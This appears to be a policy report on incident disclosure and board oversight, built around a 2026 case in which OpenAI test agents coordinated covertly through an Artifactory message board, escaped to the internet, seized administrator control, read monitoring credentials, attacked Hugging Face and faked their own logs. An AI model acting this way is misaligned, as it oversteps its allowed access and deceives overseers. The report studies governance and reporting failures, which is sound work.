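| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* draws on Hugging Face's report, which also dates the break-in to July 11 and adds that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Willison dates OpenAI's question to Hugging Face to July 16 rather than July 17 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

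Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until about a week after it happened. The company was therefore silent between July 13 and July 20 because it had not detected the attack, and no disclosure rule could have shortened that silence.

The two companies made the connection by talking to each other. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. During its own response, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and seen the name of an OpenAI server. Each company's evidence was much easier to understand alongside the other's, which is a practical reason to tell possible victims early, even when the facts are incomplete.

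The agents were still active when the alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on July 19. OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained further control of OpenAI's own research systems and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the company's monitoring tool, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). No board committee could have met quickly enough to help, so such decisions have to belong to staff who already have the authority to stop a test.

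OpenAI publicly admitted the attack soon after it understood what had happened. OpenAI (2026) outlined the attack on July 21 but called Artifactory only "internally hosted third-party software", because JFrog was still working on fixes. Many people wanted more detail. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after completing its review, and did so 36 days after the first admission.

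Part of that delay was an ordinary embargo that protected JFrog's other customers. The embargo gave OpenAI no reason to delay a confidential briefing to its own directors.

### Warnings in May, June and July

The agents had been misbehaving for weeks before the attack. They were supposed to work separately, but by OpenAI's account they began leaving each other notes in Artifactory on May 12. By May 26 some had reached the internet without permission. OpenAI reconstructed much of this history afterwards, but its staff saw parts of it at the time.

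In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were getting forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move around the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

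Agents overloaded Artifactory on July 4, and it went down. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weak points and rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and agents regained internet access on July 8.

According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. But the team that saw the activity in May knew some of the facts, and the responders on June 27 had connected the message board to movement through the network. The repair on July 5 and 6 addressed stolen credentials and a software flaw, but not the larger problem that agents could find new flaws and share them.

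OpenAI gives two slightly different judgments of these failures. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have and acknowledges weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs. The second judgment seems fairer, because by July 5 the company had evidence of forbidden internet access, movement through its network and an administrator-level compromise, all involving the same service.

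The decision on June 27 is partly excusable because ExploitGym is supposed to make agents attack things, so an alert about attack-like behavior during the test might look like the test working normally. That excuse doesn't apply to movement outside the assigned target. A rule based on which boundary an agent has crossed would be easier to apply than one based on whether its behavior looks hostile.

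The staff also raised concerns before the attack, including in emails to executives about poor monitoring that the *New York Times* described in September (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*).

OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

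### How JFrog fixed Artifactory

OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw on July 6, the day after finding the administrator-level compromise. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* records a fix on July 15, nine days after OpenAI's report, for a flaw that matches OpenAI's description. JFrog published its advisory about that flaw on July 27, so customers had 12 days to install the fix before JFrog described the problem publicly.

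That is well within even the 30-day deadlines that Project Zero and Anthropic are moving to. But the agents could use more than one flaw, and the first fix did not stop them. JFrog released fixes for nine more flaws on July 27, and on August 12 it fixed another, which OpenAI's agents had begun exploiting on July 9.

JFrog rated that last flaw medium severity. OpenAI's agents had used it to replace a trusted software package with one they controlled, although OpenAI found no sign that any other job ran the replacement. A supplier's rating describes the risk to a typical customer, and few customers have hundreds of persistent agents inside their networks. A developer should assess a supplier's flaw itself before telling a committee that the flaw is only moderately serious.

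JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) praised OpenAI for reporting the flaws immediately and said OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". If that event was the alert on July 19, OpenAI must have received fixes before other customers, because the nine fixes did not reach the public until eight days later. Giving early fixes to the customer under attack would be sensible, but it would also show how much a supplier can do privately during an embargo.

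JFrog updated its cloud service itself, but customers who ran their own copies had to install the fixes, which left them with a patch gap. A later critical flaw in Artifactory, with no stated connection to the OpenAI incident, shows the danger of that gap. JFrog fixed the flaw on August 28. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) reports that the US agency CISA added it to its list of flaws under attack five days later, on September 2. By late October, JFrog was releasing some security updates without identifying the flaws, to give customers time to upgrade.

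OpenAI's agents exploited the first Artifactory flaw on June 26, before JFrog knew about it. Five of the twelve preferences in the six-event model put some other event before attacks. A case that starts with attacks, as this one did, fails all five, whatever the vendor does next.

Householder's rules would also bar a new embargo once attackers are using a flaw. Yet three weeks passed between OpenAI's report and JFrog's advisory. The silence was probably reasonable at first, because the only known attackers were agents inside OpenAI and a public warning might have drawn in others. But that depended heavily on OpenAI keeping its agents contained. They were no longer contained after July 8, but OpenAI didn't know, so neither company could reconsider the timetable.

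### When did OpenAI's safety committee know?

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety and security practices. OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that it was regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure controls and their effects. The committee must therefore have known something by that date, one day after the company linked its agents to Hugging Face.

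OpenAI's later statements add little. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying on July 24 that the committee was overseeing the review. In a July 28 update, OpenAI promised to go through the results with the committee once it finished the review. The technical report confirms that the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance processes and that response teams reported regularly to executives.

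None of these accounts includes when anyone first told the committee, or whether the committee had heard about the forbidden internet access in May, the decision on June 27 or the administrator-level compromise on July 5. OpenAI has not documented when the full board learned of the incident either. METR and Redwood Research, the outside investigators, looked only at July 7 to 13, so their inquiry was not designed to answer these questions.

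OpenAI dated many of the agents' actions to the minute but has not published the date of the first briefing to the people overseeing the company. An outsider can therefore work out when an agent created an administrator account but not when the overseers learned of it. Publishing the briefing date would not help an attacker.

The new response plan has a similar gap. It describes when staff must escalate misbehavior, which teams must respond and who may restart a test. It sets time limits in minutes for researchers and security engineers, but no time limit for telling the committee.

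### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI's board knew about an earlier breach that the public did not learn of until July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

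OpenAI executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided against a public announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the breach a national security threat. OpenAI did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

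The decision worried some employees, who feared China or another adversary could steal the same kind of information. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to prevent such theft. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the intrusion and told the board before he joined.

The company's two reasons for silence are open to criticism. Neither was that disclosure could help other attackers copy the method or alert the intruder to the investigation. The first reason holds only if customers and partners were the only outsiders with an interest in the breach, but governments and other developers might also have wanted to know that someone was stealing AI designs. The second depends on a judgment about the hacker's identity that the FBI was probably better placed to make.

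The internal disclosure is easier to defend. Several hundred people worked at OpenAI in 2023, and the story stayed out of the press for about 15 months after the meeting. One case can't establish a leak rate, and the story did eventually get out. But a company that can tell its whole staff about a breach can hardly argue that its board is too large to trust with the same information.

Nobody outside the company knows what the board did with the information. It may have demanded better security, or heard a short account and taken no further action. Informing the board is useful only if directors learn enough to ask questions and later hear whether the company fixed the problem.

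### Yahoo's 2014 breach

At Yahoo, the important facts got stuck between the security team and the people who could have acted on them. In late 2014, hackers working with Russian intelligence officers stole data on at least 500 million accounts. It included names, email addresses, telephone numbers, birth dates and scrambled passwords, and some security questions and answers. Yahoo told the public in September 2016, almost two years later. (An even larger theft in 2013 is a separate case, which Yahoo discovered only in 2016.)

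An independent committee of Yahoo's board investigated the breach, and the company summarized the findings in its March 2017 annual report. By December 2014, the security team understood that the attacker had copied backup files of the user database. Senior executives and lawyers knew that a state-sponsored hacker had got into some accounts. Yahoo notified 26 users the hacker had specifically targeted and consulted law enforcement.

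The committee could not establish how much of the security team's evidence about the copied database reached people outside that team. It found that some executives did not properly understand or investigate what the team knew, and that the lawyers had enough information to inquire further but did not. The board and its audit committee were "not adequately informed" of the severity and risks of the breach. The committee did not conclude that anyone had intentionally suppressed the information.

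Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's main business, lowered its offer by $350 million after the breaches became public. Yahoo's top lawyer resigned without severance pay, and its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, lost her annual bonus. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what US companies tell investors, fined what was left of Yahoo after the sale $35 million for failing to disclose the 2014 breach.

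A director who heard only that hackers had got into some accounts would have had a true but badly incomplete picture, because the targeting of twenty-six users requires a very different response from the copying of a database. Even the shortest briefing should include the number of people affected, or a statement that nobody yet knows it.

### Uber's payment to its hackers

Uber's senior managers understood their breach much better, and some of them hid it. In November 2016 two hackers told the company that they had taken its data, which included information about 57 million riders and drivers and the license numbers of about 600,000 US drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about an earlier breach ten days before he learned of the new one.

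Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but nobody told the FTC. In December, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program, which normally paid no more than $10,000. The hackers signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data.

A bug bounty rewards people who find and report a weakness without exploiting it for gain. These hackers had copied millions of records and demanded money. Paying them through the bounty program made the breach look like a vulnerability report, and the agreements concealed the theft behind the normal language of coordinated disclosure.

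Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the incident in September 2017. Prosecutors later showed that Sullivan had edited a written summary to remove the fact that the hackers had taken personal data. According to Bloomberg, an outside law firm uncovered the breach while examining Sullivan's team at the board's request. There is no sign that Kalanick or Sullivan had told the board in 2016. Khosrowshahi announced the breach in November 2017 and dismissed Sullivan.

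Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle with all 50 US states and the District of Columbia. The hackers pleaded guilty in 2019. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

Uber's board could have noticed the breach without seeing any technical detail. A payment of ten times the usual maximum should prompt a director to ask what the researcher found and whether anyone had taken data. AI developers now offer much larger bounties, so a large payment alone is a weaker warning, but an unusual payment with an unusual nondisclosure agreement would still be worth asking about.

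### Did secrecy or failed escalation cause the harm?

The board also learns whatever the public is told, so these cases cannot completely separate the two causes. The useful test is to imagine that the right people inside the company had received the full facts at once, but the public had learned nothing sooner.

| Case | Who knew early | What directors learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
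| Yahoo, 2014 | The security team; executives and lawyers in part | Not the full severity | September 2016 |
| Uber, 2016 | The security chief, the chief executive and a few others | Apparently nothing until 2017 | November 2017 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Executives, then all staff | Executives informed the board | July 2024, from the press |
| OpenAI, 2026 | One team in May, on-call staff in June | First date unknown; committee briefings under way by July 21 | July 21, 2026 |

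Yahoo's public silence directly harmed its users, who for almost two years had no particular reason to change their passwords or stop using the same security answers elsewhere. The earlier cause was failed escalation. The silence lasted because people with authority did not grasp what the security team knew. If the board had received the full facts in December 2014, it could have ordered password resets and a public announcement.

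Better escalation would have helped less at Uber, where the news reached the chief executive quickly. The harm came from deliberate concealment, which kept drivers from watching for misuse of their license numbers. Prosecutors said the hackers went on to attack other companies after Uber failed to report them. A rule that management must inform the board would have made the concealment a clearer violation, but people willing to mislead the FTC might have broken that rule too, so directors needed a source of information that Sullivan and Kalanick did not control.

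OpenAI told its board about its 2023 intrusion but not the public, which makes it the closest real example of the imagined test. No public evidence shows that this silence harmed customers or that telling directors and employees helped an attacker. But harm from stolen designs would be very hard for outsiders to detect, so the case is much stronger evidence for telling the board than for withholding the news from the public.

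Publishing the first Artifactory flaw on July 6, 2026, would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents found other flaws and OpenAI was the company that needed to stop the agents. The more damaging failure was in management. The July 5 responders did not know what colleagues had seen in May and June. That knowledge would have given them a much stronger reason to keep the tests off on July 7.

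Prompt notice to the safety committee might also have helped, but only under a demanding rule. If the company had been required to report any administrator-level compromise within 48 hours, it would have told the committee by July 7, the day before the agents got out again. But the committee would have had little reason to object if it had heard only about a broken package server that engineers had already rebuilt. It also needed to know that this was the third warning in six weeks, and nobody handling the incident had connected the three.

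Breaches that stay secret never become case studies, so these cases are also a biased sample and can't be used to estimate how often secrecy does harm. But at Yahoo, at Uber, and at OpenAI in 2026, the damaging silence began inside the company, before anyone had to decide what to tell the public.

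## Legal reporting deadlines that apply during an embargo

An embargo is a private agreement, so it cannot excuse a company from a legal duty to report. Several laws now give companies only days or hours to tell an authority about a flaw or a breach, often before a fix exists. Most of these reports are confidential, so a company can usually file them without ending the embargo. The main exception is the US rule for listed companies, which requires a public filing.

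| Regime | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Recipient | Confidential? | Power to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US SEC rule | The company decides that an incident is material | 4 business days | The SEC, in a public filing | No | The US Attorney General, for national security or public safety |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | The company learns of an exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Yes, but affected users must be told | Authorities may delay passing details on |
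| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Yes | Exceptional circumstances only |
| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public records law | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer has good reason to believe such an incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records law | None |
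| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as in New York | 72 hours | The state emergency agency and the attorney general | Exempt from public records law | None |
| China's vulnerability rule | The company discovers a flaw in its product | 48 hours | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Not public, but other agencies receive it | None |

All three state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to whichever authority can act on it, such as the police.

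### Reports about flaws

China's rule, in force since September 2021, is the only one of the seven that covers flaws nobody has exploited. A company that provides software or hardware in China must report a flaw in its own product within two days of finding it. The rule also restricts publication before a fix and forbids giving unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. Security researchers have long worried that the reports help China's intelligence services, and Microsoft now gives some of its partners less information because of this concern.

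In late 2021 an Alibaba engineer found Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, and reported it to the library's developers. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw only once attackers are using it. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines, which have applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix is available or, for a severe incident, within a month. The manufacturer can give only the general nature of the flaw and the attack in the 72-hour notification and leave the full description for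 the final report, when users can already install the fix.

The deadlines run from when the company learns of the attacks, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it can learn of them through a customer complaint or a news story. Companies do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws, but they must report any they learn of, even in products they no longer support. Another firm, Freshfields, says the duty already covers products sold before December 2027, when most of the Act's other requirements take effect.

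A single database of exploited, unfixed flaws would be very valuable to a spy or a criminal. The EU partly addresses this risk by letting the national team that receives a report delay sending the details to its counterparts in other countries, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*. The team can do this, for instance, while the parties to a coordinated disclosure are still working on a fix. In the most sensitive cases, ENISA initially gets only an outline. Neither measure extends the manufacturer's own reporting deadline.

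In the Artifactory case, OpenAI told JFrog on July 6 about a flaw that OpenAI's agents had already exploited, and JFrog said nothing publicly for three weeks. If the same thing happened now, this timetable would probably require JFrog to warn the EU by July 7. This is uncertain because the Act's definition of exploitation requires a "malicious actor", and an AI agent that escaped from a test may not count as one.

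Both regimes apply to products rather than to AI developers as such. The EU Act covers software that people install, such as a desktop coding assistant, and any remote service the software needs to work. It probably does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a web browser. China's rule matters mainly to Chinese developers, since the leading American developers do not offer their models in China.

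### Reports about incidents

The SEC requires any company with publicly traded shares in the US to describe a material cybersecurity incident on a public form, the 8-K, within four business days. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, a test quoted in the National Law Review's article on early filings.

The consultancy Protiviti stresses that the four days run from when the company decides the incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. A company could gain time by putting off that decision, so the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay". When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it gave an example of unreasonable delay in which a company deliberately postpones a board committee's meeting on the question beyond the time it normally takes to gather the members.

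The filing must cover the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. It can leave out technical details about a vulnerability if disclosing them would hinder the response. A company can therefore announce a breach on time and keep the flaw behind it under embargo.

If the announcement itself would endanger the country or the public, the company can ask the Attorney General for a delay. A company that only wants more time to finish a patch does not qualify. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it. Skadden (2023) reports that the FBI, the Justice Department and the SEC all issued guidance on these requests just before the rule took effect. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call records of nearly all its mobile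 customers, and it announced the theft in July after two such delays.

The EU code of practice deals with AI models directly. It is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta has refused. The time allowed for a first report depends on what happened:

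- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

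The three state laws also apply to developers directly, specifically to those that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. All three use the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or a model's escape from control.
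3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce it.

Under the first part, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable until someone is hurt. This gap is surprising because a warning would be most useful before the thief has set up the stolen model.

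Developers have less room to delay the reporting deadline in New York than in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has. Management therefore cannot extend the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion. A rulemaking power in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also allows the state to demand more information after an incident.

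### Why California did not require a report from OpenAI

The July attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of this definition. Mission Local reported that an official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the SEC's four-day rule did not apply to OpenAI because it was privately held.

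Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had reached a similar but more tentative conclusion in July. Nobody was hurt, which rules out the parts of the definition that require harm and leaves only deception. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nothing public at the time showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking rather than deception. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the actual damage was small.

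Evidence published on August 26, more than two weeks after the official testified, strengthens the case for a report. The outside investigators found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is much clearer deception than anything known in July. The question about catastrophic risk remains open, and a developer that wanted to avoid reporting could still cite that uncertainty.

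Arnold and Llerena object that the definition puts the investigation before the report, when the purpose of a report is to prompt an investigation. A developer often has to investigate to establish whether a model was deceptive or how much risk it showed. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of surprising behavior and security failures before anyone is harmed. When a full report would interfere with the response, they suggest sending a brief notice first and the details later, which is roughly how the EU Act works. They also point out that the state laws require only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of a model.

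After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026). The governor signed more AI laws on September 30, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, still lists getting enough information about serious incidents to the government as something California needs to do.

### Where an unfixed jailbreak falls

A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm is probably not reportable under any of these regimes, though the reasons differ.

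| Regime | Does it apply to the developer or its products? | An unfixed jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| SEC rule | The developer, if listed | Not an incident by itself, because nobody has broken into the company's systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Products sold in the EU | Possibly reportable once attackers use it, if it counts as a flaw in the product's security |
| EU code of practice | The developer, if it has signed | Reportable only if it leads to a serious incident |
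| State laws | The developer | Reportable only if it leads to harm on a catastrophic scale |
| China's rule | Products provided in China | Unclear, because the rule was written for conventional software flaws |

The EU Act is the hardest to apply. If a web page contains hidden instructions that make a coding assistant send its user's passwords to a stranger, the assistant's maker would have good reason to report it, because the attack harms the user through a weakness in an installed product. If a user instead persuades the same assistant to explain how to make a nerve agent, which could easily be more dangerous, no computer has been compromised and the Act's definitions fit badly.

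The state laws apply to jailbreaks indirectly. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether the developer follows its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. But a company would struggle to use that defense if it told the public that its biology safeguards worked when its staff knew of a jailbreak that defeated them.

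Developers can redact their published documents to protect cybersecurity or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer can therefore acknowledge that a safeguard has a weakness without publishing the prompt that exploits it.

The finder of a jailbreak does not have to tell the state either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the disclosure advocacy group Disclose.io, reviewed ten state bills, four of them now law, and found that none regulates security researchers. For most unfixed jailbreaks, then, no legal deadline requires the company to tell anyone outside it, and directors will learn of the flaw only if an internal rule requires it.

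### One intrusion, hour by hour

A fictional American developer has shares trading in New York, has signed the EU code, and sells a desktop coding assistant in Europe. On a Friday afternoon in March 2027, its security team confirms that an intruder used a previously unknown flaw in the assistant to take over an employee's computer, then copied the weights of a frontier model. Nobody has been hurt. All times are Eastern.

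| Hours | Date and time | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, March 5, 4 p.m. | The team confirms the attack |
| 24 | Saturday, March 6, 4 p.m. | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 48 | Sunday, March 7, 4 p.m. | Report to the Chinese ministry, if the company provides the assistant in China |
| 72 | Monday, March 8, 4 p.m. | Full notification under the Cyber Resilience Act; New York and Illinois reports, if the theft qualifies |
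| 74 | Monday, March 8, 6 p.m. | The company decides that the theft is material |
| 120 | Wednesday, March 10, 4 p.m. | First report to the EU's AI Office under the code |
| About 170 | Friday, March 12, 5:30 p.m. | Public filing with the SEC |
| 264 | Tuesday, March 16, 4 p.m. | The company releases a fix for the assistant |
| 360 | Saturday, March 20, 4 p.m. | California report, if the theft qualifies |
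| 600 | Tuesday, March 30, 4 p.m. | Final report on the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act |

On the facts so far, the three state reports are not due, because the theft has not led to death or injury. If someone later used the stolen model to hurt people, the state reporting periods would start when the developer discovered the harm or had good reason to believe it had happened.

The public learns of the theft on March 12, four days before the fix is available. The filing can leave out how the intruder got in, so the flaw stays secret. But the company also has to tell affected users of the assistant about the flaw, and the EU Act sets no fixed number of hours for that. The company could reasonably begin by advising them to switch off one feature, which protects them without explaining the attack.

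Filing one report does not remove the duty to file another. New York's duties, for example, add to those under other laws, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026). Staff will be writing several accounts of the same events while still investigating them, and those accounts may later become evidence in court. The board needs to know early, partly so that someone with authority can check that the accounts agree.

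### What directors need to know before a filing

The first deadline in the example falls on a Saturday, 24 hours after the discovery. Few boards can meet that quickly, and the EU Act doesn't require them to approve the warning. A sensible company would authorize its security and legal staff in advance to send it. Those staff would call the chair or the head of the safety committee at the same time, so that the company's directors learn of the exploited flaw no later than the European agency does.

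The SEC's deadline is more flexible and requires more judgment. Whether a stolen model matters to investors depends on its value, who took it and what they might do with it. Directors are well placed to question management's answer, but they need the facts before Monday evening to do so. If management waited for a board meeting two weeks away, seven of the reports in the table would be due or settled by then.

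An officer can sign the 8-K without the board, but most of the directors have to sign the annual report. Weil's *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin* explains that the annual report must describe how the company manages and governs cybersecurity risk, including how the board or its committee hears about such risks. A listed AI developer therefore has to describe its escalation process to investors every year, and if staff regularly bypass that process, the directors have signed a misleading document.

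Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and the four-day deadline will apply to it once its registration takes effect. Its directors are exposed even earlier, because US law lets investors sue them personally if the registration statement leaves out a material fact. A director's main defense is that she made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the statement was complete. She could hardly rely on that defense if she had agreed never to ask about unfixed flaws.

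The EU's early reports are a useful model for briefing a board. They cover the affected product, the general nature of the problem and what the company has done about it, which is roughly what a director needs.

### Trading on an undisclosed flaw

Under US law, a company insider who has important information that the public lacks must either disclose it or refrain from trading the company's shares. When that information is about an embargoed flaw, a director who has been told about it cannot disclose it, so she has to stop trading.

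The best-known controversy involved Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich. On November 29, 2017, five weeks before the public learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, he sold Intel shares worth about $39 million. The sale left him with 250,000 shares, the minimum Intel required him to own. Intel said that the sale was unrelated to the flaws and followed a prearranged trading plan, but Krzanich had adopted that plan on October 30, about five months after Google told Intel about the flaws. Two senators asked for an investigation, but regulators brought no public case against him.

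The episode also shows how hard it is to judge in advance whether a flaw is material. Intel's shares fell only about 3% on the day these widespread flaws became public.

In guidance on cybersecurity disclosure published on February 21, 2018, the SEC warned that insider trading law can apply to information about cybersecurity risks and incidents, "including vulnerabilities and breaches". Knowing about a flaw can therefore restrict insiders from trading even if nobody has exploited it and no report is due. The SEC also encouraged companies to consider stopping insiders from trading during an investigation of a significant incident.

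The SEC later tightened the rules for prearranged trading plans. Since 2023, directors and officers have had to certify when adopting a plan that they hold no important secret information, then wait at least 90 days before the first trade. Under that rule, Krzanich could not have sold shares through his plan until January 28, 2018, more than three weeks after the flaws became public.

A jailbreak can also affect a company's share price. In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of one report about one jailbreak. If Anthropic had been publicly traded, a director who knew about that report and expected the government to act would have been unwise to sell shares. Leaving the jailbreak prompt out of the director's briefing would not have changed this, because investors care about the flaw's existence and consequences, and a director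 needs to know about both.

Keeping the list of informed people short does not solve the problem of insider trading either. In August 2017 Equifax, a credit reporting company, was secretly dealing with the theft of data on more than 140 million people and had not told Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of its US businesses. Ying worked it out from the unusual requests his team was getting, texted a colleague that "We may be the one breached", and looked up how a similar breach had affected a competitor's share price. He then sold nearly $1 million of Equifax stock, avoiding a loss of more than $117,000, and later went to prison for four months. A company handling a serious breach should therefore bar anyone who might guess from trading its stock, without telling them why.

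Frequent briefings could keep directors from trading for much of the year. If a board heard about four material flaws a year and each stayed secret for 30 days, its members would be unable to trade for up to 120 days, in addition to the weeks around quarterly results when companies commonly bar insiders from trading. But most flaws will not be material, and a director who wants to sell regularly can adopt a trading plan when she knows of no material flaw. The inconvenience is therefore a poor reason to keep directors uninformed.

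Trustees may not have the problem. According to Fortune's account of Anthropic's filing, members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, cannot directly hold company stock. But they could still learn something important about another company. JFrog, for example, trades on Nasdaq, so anyone at OpenAI who heard in early July that agents had taken over Artifactory through an unknown flaw had secret information about a listed supplier. A briefing on a supplier's flaw should therefore include a warning not to trade the supplier's shares.

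## What outside investigators and staff may pass on

Directors, regulators or the public may learn of an unfixed flaw from management, from an outside investigator whom the company has given access, or from an employee who decides to speak. What investigators and employees may disclose depends on contracts, company policies and whistleblower law, which are separate from any embargo on the flaw itself.

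### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is unusually well documented. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, conducted it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, and spent six days in its offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the agreement's terms.

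OpenAI chose the period the investigators would examine, June 26 to July 13, and the agreement limited them to seven questions about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists some of what this scope left out: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, and whether its own investigation and planned repairs were good enough. A safety committee would need independent answers on these points. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings, but CrowdStrike did so as OpenAI's adviser.

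The investigators took no payment, in line with METR's usual policy. But they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000, to analyze far more text than three people could read.

Just before the agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes that proposal, so readers can compare what METR wanted with what it got.

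| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, but access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind the rest |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
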